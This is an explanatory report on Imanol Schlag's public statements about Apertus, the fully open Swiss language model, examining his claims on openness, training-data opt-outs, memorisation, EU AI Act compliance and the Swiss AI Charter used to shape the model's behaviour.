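# Imanol Schlag's public statements on Apertus and open AI

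## Who Imanol Schlag is, what Apertus is, and where he has spoken about it

Imanol Schlag is a research scientist at the ETH AI Center in Zurich and one of three people who lead Apertus, a large language model that Swiss public institutions released on 2 September 2025. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Private companies, mostly American or Chinese, make nearly all of the well-known ones. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They published the code and documented the training data along with the model. In interviews, press releases and talks, Schlag has argued for building AI this way.

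His co-leads are Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, both professors at EPFL. Press releases regularly quote all three, so their statements are easy to confuse. In the launch release, the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, Jaggi spoke of providing a "blueprint" for trustworthy AI, and Bosselut called the model's release "the beginning of a journey".

Schlag began with an informatics apprenticeship at a Swiss bank, according to his homepage. He then studied computer science at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, and artificial intelligence at St Andrews in Scotland. In 2023 he finished a doctorate at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA under Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. He also did research internships at Meta, Google and Microsoft, so he has worked at some of the companies whose practices he now criticises. In February 2024 he joined the ETH AI Center, where he teaches a master's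 course on training very large networks.

His doctorate dealt with fast weight programmers, neural networks that rewrite part of their own weights while they read. One such design is the DeltaNet. A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, compares every new token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones, and the cost climbs steeply as the text gets longer. A linear Transformer saves that work by keeping a memory of fixed size, a matrix W. It writes each token into W as a pair of vectors: a key k, which serves as an address, and a value v, which is the content. If the network only ever adds new pairs, the memory fills up and old entries blur into new ones. The DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already returns for that key, and then writes only the difference:

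W_t = W_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

For each token, the network computes β_t, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the new value overwrites the old one.

Schlag (2026) writes "I invented the DeltaNet" in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, slides from May 2026, and adds that some of the strongest open-weight models now use it. "Co-invented" would be more accurate, since the paper behind DeltaNet, *Linear Transformers are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), has Kazuki Irie as joint first author and Schmidhuber as third author.

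### Apertus 1.0

Apertus is Latin for "open". The first release came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The training data for both models was 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and modify the models for research or commercial purposes. The team trained them on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 chips at once. Schlag told Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who wrote *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), that the core group was about 20 research staff over six months, and that some 80 other people gave less of their time.

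The language figure given for Apertus counts the languages in its training data, not those in which it can hold a conversation. The figure also varies, from over 1,500 in the announcement of July 2025 to more than 1,000 at the launch and more than 1,800 in later press coverage. The July announcement, the EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*, originally credited the model with "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, but the editors later changed the word to "capability". Schlag writes on his slides that Apertus is conversational in "dozens" of languages.

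Apertus is not an app, so anyone who downloads it still needs a server to run it on and an interface for typing questions. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, described it as a foundation for others to adapt, not a rival to ChatGPT. By then people had downloaded it more than four million times. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments, which is probably a better measure of how much Apertus is used, since people can download it for free and never use it. The team then released version 1.5 in July 2026.

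### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Companies use the word "open" to mean quite different things, and much of Schlag's argument depends on distinguishing these meanings. In his talks, he sorts developers into three columns.

A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one whose developer keeps the weights, training code and training data private. Users send it questions and see its outputs.

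Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, but its training data is not released. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an example. Its users can adapt it and keep their queries in-house, but they cannot check what it was trained on.

A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or the means to reconstruct it, so an outsider with enough computing power could repeat the training from the beginning. Apertus is fully open, and so is OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2.

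Swissinfo calls this last kind "open source", and so does the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. Lambert also treats openness as a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron family in between because it comes with much but not all of its training data. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla calls any model with downloadable weights "open". Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully open models are therefore rare, at least among the prominent ones, and Mozilla's chief technology officer singles out the Swiss model as a complete release.

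Schlag's columns call for a little caution because he lists SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore's national AI programme, as fully open. Sanders and Schneier report that its recent versions are largely adaptations of open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data nobody outside those companies has seen. A SEA-LION version based on Apertus would fit the fully open column much better. Schlag also puts Google and the French company Mistral in two columns each, which is reasonable because both keep some models closed and release the weights of others.

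### What he has said, and when

Schlag was giving talks about the project well before its model could be downloaded. His homepage lists a May 2024 address to the Swiss publishers' association. Publishers have a direct stake in the project because they own much of the text that language models learn from. In November 2024 he took part in an AI programme of the public broadcaster SRF, and in March 2025 he gave expert comment to *Echo der Zeit*, SRF's radio current-affairs programme. That same month he was a guest on *Redefining AI*, a podcast by the software company Squirro. In July 2025 he spoke in Swiss German on *Prompt Zero*, a podcast of the newspaper Blick.

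The records of these appearances give dates and audiences but little else. Squirro's page *Dr. Imanol Schlag* is typical. It contains a short biography and a promise of "insights on the future of AI", but no transcript. Attributing any particular argument to him on that basis would be rash.

More is known about a talk he gave on 24 June 2025, because its host, the Swiss company Panter, wrote a summary. It covers the history of chatbots, the Alps machine (which Panter reports Schlag "can't stop raving" about) and the legal standards the model was to meet. Only one sentence is in his own words, in which he says Switzerland is "deliberately setting a counterpoint" to the dominant models, most of them American in outlook. Panter also co-initiated the Swiss {ai} Weeks, the event series built around the new model, and the summary ends with an offer of its services. The summary is decent evidence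 of the topics he covered but weaker evidence of his exact claims, since it is often unclear whether a statement is Schlag's or Panter's.

The two universities announced the model in July 2025, during the week of a Geneva summit on open language models where Schlag gave a keynote. In the EPFL AI Center's announcement, he briefly made the argument he has been making ever since: fully open models "enable high-trust applications", research into the risks and opportunities of AI needs them, and transparency makes it possible to comply with regulation.

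Schlag's most widely repeated sentence dates from the launch on 2 September: "Apertus is built for the public good." In the EPFL AI Center's launch release, he also called it one of the few fully open models of its size and the first to make multilingualism, transparency and compliance part of the design from the start. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company and strategic partner of the project, published the same text under its own name. AIhub's *Apertus* (2025) reprinted it nine days later, so the three publications contain a single statement by Schlag. Apart from a later interview, most readers probably know him through these copies. The phrase may not have originated with him, because "built for the public good" was already in the headline of the July announcement, two months before the launch release quoted him.

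Slashdot's item on the launch wrongly credits Schlag with describing Apertus as a demonstration that AI can be public infrastructure, much like utilities or transport. The original release attributes that remark to Joshua Tan, who runs the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that hosts the model. Schlag does use related language on his 2026 slides, which describe AI as "becoming critical infrastructure".

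That autumn, all three co-leads spoke with the EPFL professor Marcel Salathé on an episode of the EPFL AI Center's *Inside AI Podcast*. The published summary lists subjects from memorisation to Romansh to the Swiss AI Charter (the principles that the team used to shape the model's behaviour), but does not attribute statements to individual speakers. On 28 October the think tank interface (2025) hosted an hour-long online conversation between Schlag and Nicole Lemke on what it takes to turn political talk of AI sovereignty into reality. The event notice includes no answers to that question. A month later the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle showed *Apertus*, a seven-minute film by Sabine Olff (2025). The accompanying text attributes views to "its developers" and does not name Schlag.

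Schlag explains his thinking most fully in a German-language interview of about five pages in *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review of the chatbot's first three years published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The interview is undated, but the publication cites prices from October 2025 and a television programme of 14 October, which places it in the autumn after Apertus was launched. He explains how a large model can teach a small one, concedes that working without unlawful data is perhaps a bit harder, and compares the power demand of Alps with that of railway trains. He also goes well beyond the themes of the press releases. He calls some of the salaries American companies pay AI researchers "absurd", says the labs have no magic that public institutions lack, and predicts that useful robots are still many years away. The interviewer's follow-up questions drew out claims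 that could prove wrong, which makes the interview more useful for testing his case.

Sanders and Schneier talked to Schlag in November 2025 and published in February 2026. They mostly paraphrase him. They had advocated publicly built AI since soon after ChatGPT appeared, and their account is sympathetic. It is useful for the specific claims it attributes to Schlag by name, such as the staffing estimate above and his complaint that maintaining a model for civic use takes a lot of work that produces no publications and doesn't count towards tenure. Other passages, including one about not wanting political input into the project, refer only to "the Apertus team" or "the scientists". Those could reflect the views of any of the leads, or of none in particular.

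Schlag's slides come from two talks in spring 2026. He gave the first on 21 April, also under the title *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026), and a revised version in May. On 29 May he spoke about Apertus at IDSIA, his old institute, and SUPSI (2026), the university that co-runs IDSIA, published an abstract of the talk. He presumably chose the slides' wording himself, but the slides leave out what he said while showing them, and their brevity makes claims sound firmer than they may have been in the room. Both sets include the line "no illegal data; no memorisation" without qualification. In the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung interview, the corresponding claim is that the team used methods to prevent memorisation and therefore *thinks* it respects copyright.

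In the April version, Schlag had a slide describing the current AI industry as "undemocratic", "untrustworthy" and "unrepresentative". In the May version he dropped that slide and complained in a new heading that a few people write the behaviour of models "behind closed doors". His complaint about concentrated power is much the same in both, but its target is narrower in May.

His two later statements are also quotations from press releases. When version 1.5 came out in July 2026, he said in the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and is meant as a trustworthy base for others to build on. On 17 September, the team announced that Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, would offer Apertus 1.5 in its chatbot Lumo and pass on feedback from users who agree to share it. Schlag called the arrangement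 a game changer and said, "Real-world feedback is the one ingredient that open models have been missing," as quoted by Mélissa Anchisi (2026) in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*.

The trade magazine Netzwoche took the German wording in *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) from ETH Zurich. It differs noticeably from the English, in which Lumo users "will be able to" contribute feedback to research on a "publicly developed" model. In the German version, "we" are already receiving that feedback, for "our" model, and public development isn't mentioned. Both versions make the same point about what open models lack, and that point is safe to attribute to Schlag, but a press officer could just as easily have chosen the words.

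## His case for transparency and lawful training data

In the July 2025 announcement, Schlag gave three reasons for making a model fully open: trust, research and legal compliance. He explained the reasoning behind each in his 2026 slides.

A court or hospital choosing a model may want to know what data it was trained on. Staff can inspect the training data for Apertus, but with a closed or open-weight model they have to rely on what the developer tells them. In April Schlag accused the industry of "opaque data practices, use of illegal data, no reproducibility". He writes that open data and reproducibility are "foundational to science", and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." He also sees a "regulatory gap", because the EU AI Act requires transparency that "current models cannot provide".

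The research argument is probably the strongest of the three. The Apertus team planted marked texts in its training data at known frequencies, so that anyone can later test how much of them the model retained. Outsiders can't run that experiment on a model whose data they have never seen. The argument about trust needs some qualification, since nobody can read 15 trillion tokens. Most users will still have to trust someone, but they can now trust an independent researcher and not only the seller. The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act requires a summary of the training data, and a company can write one while keeping the data secret.

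### How the team prepared the data

Most of the training text came from public datasets that other groups had assembled from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file when it visits. If a newspaper started blocking AI crawlers in 2023, its articles from 2015 are still in the archive. Most developers who use the archive never check whether a site has since blocked crawlers.

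The Apertus team applied websites' AI-crawler opt-outs retroactively. *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, describes how the team ranked web domains by how much text they contributed and took the top million English and top million non-English ones. The team fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025 and looked for rules aimed at AI crawlers. Where a site blocked them, the team deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens, and Schlag gives the same figures on his slides.

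Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that goes this far. They put the total removed at more than 2.5 million documents. That figure looks too low for a filter that removed 8% of the English text, and it may cover only some of the datasets.

The team documents gaps in the filter. It did not check domains outside the two lists, and if a site had no robots.txt file available, the team treated its text as usable. The team also reused the January 2025 list for version 1.5, whose data runs to April 2026, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). A site that first blocked AI crawlers in June 2025 would keep out later crawls, but its older pages could apparently still be in the training data. The retroactive filter was meant to solve this problem, which will get worse with each version unless the team updates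 the list.

The filters for personal and toxic content were cruder. Pattern-matching software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. It did not cover names or home addresses, and the team did not apply it to code and mathematics data because it produced too many false positives there. For toxic text, the team trained classifiers in nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. Most of the 1,811 languages in the data had no toxicity filter. Schlag's slides list the removal of "PII, toxic & harmful content" (PII is personally identifiable information) but do not mention these limits.

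### What respecting opt-outs costs

Before the launch, Schlag, Jaggi and Bosselut jointly supervised a study of what a model loses when its developers respect opt-outs. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the data compliance gap, the difference in test scores between two models that are identical except that one was trained on the full dataset and the other on the dataset with opted-out content removed.

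They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2. On the other nine, it trailed by about 0.3 points on average. Both differences are negligible, so their description of the gap as "close to 0%" is fair.

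They then removed 1,158 news sites as well, as if every news publisher had opted out. The average barely changed, at 42.6. Performance did not drop even on questions about politics and recent events, which the researchers attributed to other sites republishing the news.

The compliant model did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool language models. To test specialised fields, the researchers took a partly trained compliant model and added back the excluded pages from one field at a time. News and science pages made no consistent difference. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, medical pages raised the model's score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. After only 100 billion tokens, they lowered the first score slightly and raised the second by 0.6.

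That pattern is a reason for caution about Apertus, whose larger version has nearly fifty times as many parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Small models with little training learn so little medicine that removing the best medical sources makes little visible difference. Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap grows with model size. In their July announcement, the universities accurately reported "virtually no performance degradation" for everyday tasks and general knowledge, but left out the medical result. Schlag was closer to the study's findings when he conceded in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung interview that working without unlawful data is perhaps a bit harder.

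### The Goldfish objective

Besides filtering the training data, the team changed how the model learns to make it less likely to repeat that data word for word. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* and found that it greatly reduced memorisation in models with billions of parameters, with little or no loss in test scores.

In ordinary training, a model guesses each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the weights according to how wrong the guess was. The Goldfish objective skips some of those corrections:

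L = −(1/|G|) Σ G_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

P is the probability the model gave to the correct token x_i. G_i is 1 if that token counts and 0 if the software skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. For Apertus, the team skipped 2% of tokens on average.

If the software skips "seven" in the sentence "The keeper counted seven ships before dawn", the model still reads the word and uses it to predict "ships", but it is never trained to predict "seven" after "counted". When it later generates the sentence, it has to guess that word, and it may well write "three" or "the" and depart from the original.

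The gap has to fall in the same place each time the sentence appears. If the software chose a new place each time, the model would learn "seven" on the second or third reading. The software therefore bases its choice on a hash of the 50 tokens before each position. A hash is a scrambling formula that always gives the same output for the same input, so identical passages get identical gaps.

To measure the effect, the team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. The team reports that the method suppressed word-for-word recall even when a passage appeared 128 times, and that this was the first evaluation of the method at such a scale.

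This is good evidence that the rule works on exact copies, the case it handles best, but copies on the web are often inexact. If one site adds a caption or changes a word, the hash changes for the next 50 tokens and the rule skips different tokens, so the model could learn the whole text from several versions of an article. A model can also guess a skipped word correctly, especially in a famous quotation. The technical report has a subsection on failure cases, so the team knows that recall is not zero.

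In the public summary for version 1.5, the team overstates what the method can do, writing that Goldfish "disables verbatim memorization of text sequences longer than 50 tokens". Goldfish drops one token in fifty only on average. If each token has a 2% chance of being dropped, a stretch of 100 tokens has about a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of containing no gap, and the model could in principle learn it whole. Schlag's slides use the phrase "no memorisation", but "little measured memorisation of exact copies" would be accurate.

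Filtering alone reduces verbatim copying much less. Fan and colleagues, who did not use Goldfish, gave their models the openings of New York Times articles and compared the continuations with the originals. On their measure of the longest unbroken match, the model trained on all the data scored 23.1 and the compliant one scored 21.3. The compliant model was also slightly worse at answering questions about the facts in those articles.

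### "No illegal data"

The other half of that line on Schlag's slides is harder to defend. SUPSI's abstract for his May talk makes a similar claim, that the team trained "exclusively on public data with copyright compliance". But publicly available text can still be under copyright. A newspaper, for example, still owns the articles on its website even if anyone can read them.

EU copyright law allows people to mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. The team's filter follows this rule closely, but the rule only requires developers to respect objections, and someone who has never heard of robots.txt has not agreed to anything. Whoever runs a website also controls its robots.txt, so a novelist whose chapter appears on a fan site has no say in what that file contains.

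The evidence most awkward for Schlag's position comes from the study he co-supervised. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of their dataset for documents that share a run of 50 words or word-pieces with a New York Times article. The newspaper had opted out, so the compliant version excluded its pages. The share of matching documents fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, which leaves about three quarters of the matches in place. Many of these were republished articles. Some may be licensed or short enough to count as quotation, but a filter that works by website can't separate those from the rest. Republication is also why removing the news sites lowered the model's test performance so little, since other sites in the training data still carried much of the news.

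Dataset licences don't settle the question either. The summary for version 1.5 gives a licence for each major source. For example, it lists GigaSpeech, a collection of recordings from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But people who compile a dataset can license only their compilation, not recordings that belong to others. The team's own policy excludes "share-alike" licences, yet for one speech dataset it lists both a share-alike licence and a permissive one, and does not specify which part it used.

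On Swiss law, the technical report refers readers to an assessment by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer. The report also lists both as project advisers, so their analysis may be right, but it is not independent. The law on personal data is unsettled too. The European Data Protection Board opened a consultation on draft guidelines for web scraping in generative AI only in July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026).

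Jaggi chose his words more carefully in an interview with ti&m, a Swiss IT company. Asked about training "exclusively on legal data", he replied that the team uses publicly available data and respects opt-outs. People can check both facts, which are enough to set Apertus apart from developers accused of training on pirated books. In the technical report, the team writes that many open-weight models "allegedly" include illegal material. Schlag omits that qualifier in his slides and presents "use of illegal data" as a fact about the industry.

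Full openness lets rightsholders check whether a model was trained on their work, which they can rarely do. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that a rightsholder who sues must prove that the developer used the work. A publisher can search Apertus's training data for that evidence, but may need a court order to get it from the developer of a closed model. The Apertus team has made itself easier to sue than its competitors, which suggests that it believes its claims.

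Sanders and Schneier object that the people who wrote the training data get nothing. Some companies that once took text without asking now pay for part of it, in a market that Sanders and Schneier put at about a billion dollars. They argue that if public developers stay out of that market, their data could fall behind in quality, and the value their models create won't reach everyone whose work went into them. According to the summary for version 1.5, the team has no commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. Schlag has not answered this objection in his slides or press statements. He could reply that licenses for paid text usually forbid redistribution, so a developer who bought it could no longer publish the training data. That would explain why the team doesn't license text commercially, but the writers would still be unpaid.

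### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

Both sets of Schlag's slides include a table comparing Apertus with models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta and OpenAI. The last row, "EU AI Act Art 53 compliance", has a tick for Apertus and crosses for all the others.

Article 53 gives the makers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content on an official template. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. None of the four duties requires anyone to release training data, and Apertus goes well beyond them.

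The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). So a cross for an old model such as GPT-4 marked a duty that OpenAI did not yet have to meet.

The crosses in Schlag's table were better supported for newer models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found only four documents labelled as summaries, plus a similar one from Microsoft. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral had published none. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, described much the same situation in March, a month before Schlag's first talk. Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company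 Bria AI had published summaries, as Apertus had, but none of the three is in his table.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and whether a rightsholder could act on it. Apertus came first, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. *Updates from Providers!* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the study, called Apertus's summary "a role model". This is the best outside support for Schlag's tick, but the scores measure how well a developer describes its data, so a developer that honestly listed pirated books could still earn full marks.

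The table has since gone out of date. By December 2026 the group had found 80 summaries, and most of the companies to which Schlag gave a cross had published one for a newer model. These are some of the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
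| Meta Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Alibaba is missing from the group's lists. Small models from the French company Pleias now score slightly higher than Apertus.

AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) records that Apertus 1.5 got a C and a C+ in August because the team had ticked "yes" to using web crawlers but left out the details. Its later grades are much better. The overall gap between Apertus and the large companies is still wide, and the lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. A comparison that gave Apertus a tick and the others a low grade would now be more accurate than one with a tick and four crosses.

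No authority is known to have confirmed any of the marks in Schlag's table. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. The EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv that some concern copyright, but she did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Even a finding in Apertus's favour would not settle the claim of "no illegal data", because the AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly but won't examine individual works or rule on copyright disputes, which stay with national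 courts.

### The dispute over the licence

The exemption for open-source models depends on the licence. Apertus is released under Apache 2.0, but people who download it from the team's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also agree to an acceptable use policy, which complicates its claim to the exemption. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant wondered whether the model would meet the organisation's definition of open-source AI, then mentioned the policy with a sad face.

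The participants' main objection is that the policy adds obligations that Apache 2.0 does not contain. Users must protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against legal claims arising from their use of the model, and take responsibility under data protection law for any personal data it produces. The team also "strongly" advises them to download, every six months, a filter that removes details of people who have asked for deletion. The team acknowledges in the policy that the training data and the model may contain personal information, so its lawyers evidently did not assume that the clean-up had removed all of it.

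According to a reply in the thread, someone who has accepted the policy can pass on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, and recipients need to follow only that licence. On this reading, the model is open and the extra terms bind only those who get it from the source. That seems a reasonable answer on the licence, but it is worse for privacy, because people who get a copy second-hand haven't accepted any agreement that mentions the deletion filter.

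## Safety, values and control over how a model behaves

Schlag argues that outsourcing AI puts data and behaviour in foreign hands. On his May 2026 slides, he writes that "whoever serves the model sees every query you send it" and "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". He made the same two points in April under the label "strategic risk", and complained of "models aligned to foreign interests". He therefore wants Switzerland to invest in the skills and machines to build, evaluate and run AI systems itself. Such independence from foreign providers in running and controlling digital systems is usually called digital sovereignty.

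In his June 2025 talk, Schlag presented the Swiss model as a counterpoint to American ones and made a cultural version of the argument. Panter's summary also mentions dependence on foreign infrastructure, but that point appears in the company's own closing remarks and may not be Schlag's.

### Who sees the queries

Confidentiality depends on who runs a model, which need not be the company that trained it. A hospital that runs Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own servers sends no queries to China. Apertus offers exactly the same protection. Jaggi conceded to ti&m that Apertus is the same as open-weight models in "accessibility, adaptability, and practical use".

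Choosing Apertus does not guarantee privacy. Schlag's slides list Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud providers that offer it, and an office that uses it through either one sends its queries to an American company.

According to the EPFL AI Center, the canton of Ticino runs an in-house translation service on Apertus so that staff can translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider. The Ticino company Artificialy told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for sensitive documents and for translation involving Switzerland's four national languages. Apertus's performance in those languages is a reason to choose it over Qwen, but any model on the canton's own servers would protect the documents equally well.

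### Who decides how the model behaves

Schlag's claim about behaviour is better supported. Developers choose what a model refuses and how it handles politics, mostly in post-training, which comes after the main training run and teaches the model to follow instructions and behave in chosen ways. "Decides" is a little strong for open-weight models, because users can change both behaviours with further training. But that takes skill and money, and users can't inspect the model's earlier training.

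Full openness helps most with safety, values and control over a model's behavior. With version 1.5, the team published copies of the model from successive stages of post-training, along with the data, according to that version's technical report. A researcher who notices an odd refusal can use these copies to find the stage where it first appeared.

This still leaves open whose values a model should have. A Swiss office that switches from ChatGPT to Apertus replaces an American company's choices about values with those of a Swiss research team. The team wrote its choices down in the Swiss AI Charter, which it later renamed the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

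### The Swiss AI Charter

The Charter has eleven articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. Many of the clauses would suit a chatbot from any country: the model should be accurate, admit uncertainty, refuse harmful requests, and refer people to a doctor or lawyer when needed. Article 10 reserves final control for humans and rules out "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

Article 7, on collective decision-making, is more recognisably Swiss. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and "steady, careful steps" over abrupt change. These are political preferences. Many Swiss people would agree with them, but someone who thinks climate policy needs abrupt change has reason to object to a model trained on them.

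To check whether the public shared these values, the team recruited 163 Swiss residents and kept the roughly 140 responses that passed an attention check. Each respondent read all eleven articles and rated how far chatbots should follow them. The technical report gives an average agreement of 97.3%, but that figure excludes "neutral" and "unsure" answers. With those answers included, about 91% were in favour.

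The high figure is less informative than it looks, because few people object to a principle such as "preventing harm" on its own. Disagreement tends to start when two principles conflict. When the team asked respondents to rank the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin. Collective decision-making, long-term thinking and resolving value conflicts were among the lowest, so respondents gave little weight to the most distinctively Swiss article. The team surveyed only Swiss residents, so it can't tell whether Germans or Americans would have answered differently. Its conclusion that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values" may be true, but the survey shows only that a small sample found the text acceptable.

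Sanders and Schneier object more broadly that the project is largely independent of political institutions, even though Swiss public employees lead it, public money pays for it, and public administration is one of its intended users. They report that the scientists prefer this independence because political input would add complexity and because they don't want to give up authority over their project. Sanders and Schneier point out that citizens expect more oversight of an electricity or water utility.

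A better reason for independence than convenience is that Swiss voters may well ask a chatbot about the next referendum, and a government with a stake in the result should not be able to adjust the answers. But the public can still be involved without ministers. In May, Schlag complained that a few people write the behaviour of models "behind closed doors". A few people also wrote the Charter, although they published it. Jaggi told ti&m that commercial providers should not decide such values on their own and called for a public discussion. The team has promised to open the Charter to wider participation, which would answer much of the objection without giving politicians control over training. The report for version 1.5 still refers to the Charter published with the first release.

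### How the Charter changes the model's answers

For Apertus 1.0, the team first separated controversial questions from ordinary ones. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model to rate how much the answer to each question depends on a person's ideology. This produced about 380,000 ordinary prompts and, with additions from other datasets, about 73,000 controversial ones. The classifier matched human volunteers' labels 73% of the time, but the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52% of items.

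Apertus then generated ten answers to each controversial prompt, and five other models generated more. Qwen3-32B was given the whole Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The team scored each answer by averaging the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave to each, and then had Qwen compare the five best answers in pairs.

The final step was Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a training method that rewards an answer for its rank. For a prompt x and an answer y, training reduces this quantity:

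L = (R − β log Z − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])²

R is the share of Apertus's ten original answers that scored no higher than y. π₀ is the probability of y before this training and π is its probability now. β controls how far the model may move, and Z = β(e^{1/β} − 1) keeps the probabilities consistent. L is zero when π/π₀ equals its target, e^{R/β}/Z. The team's settings give an average β of about 0.03, after adjusting for the length of answers. At that value, an answer that matches or beats all ten originals should become about 33 times as likely. One that matches or beats nine should become 1.2 times as likely, and one that matches or beats eight should fall to about a twenty-fourth of its original probability. Training moves the model towards these targets but may not reach them.

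The team's list of controversial prompts includes "how can the russina [sic] conflict end". Suppose the model gives three answers. The first is that Ukraine should give up territory in return for peace. The second is that Russia must withdraw because its invasion broke international law. The third lists possible routes to a ceasefire and what each side says about them, without giving a verdict.

Under clause 3.7, the model should avoid taking sides too soon, which favours the list. But clause 3.8 distinguishes "defending fundamental rights" from taking "contested partisan positions". If a country's right not to be invaded is fundamental, the answer calling for withdrawal may deserve the top score. The Charter doesn't settle this, so the outcome depends on how Qwen applies it. A slight leaning in the judge could matter a great deal, because a drop of two places in the ranking can turn a strong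 push towards an answer into a strong push away from it.

### The choice of judge

This is awkward for Schlag's argument, because if whoever trains a model decides its values, a Chinese company had some influence over the values of Apertus. The Swiss and Chinese governments differ on Ukraine, and Switzerland, unlike China, adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia. Nobody has shown that Qwen's scores favoured Beijing's positions, and the Charter in its instructions presumably limited any such effect. But the team's check of the judge could not have detected a political bias, for example on Taiwan, because it tested only whether Qwen correctly ranked good answers and versions of them that the team had made progressively worse with wrong facts, bad logic or typos.

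Besides the judge, the five other models that wrote answers were a foreign influence. Three came from Alibaba and two from Meta.

On his 2026 slides, Schlag writes that "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models" judges answers on the basis of the Charter, but the technical report names Qwen3-32B as the only judge. He may have been thinking of the models that wrote the answers, which were at least somewhat diverse. Using diverse judges would be a good remedy, because models from different countries might cancel out some of each other's biases.

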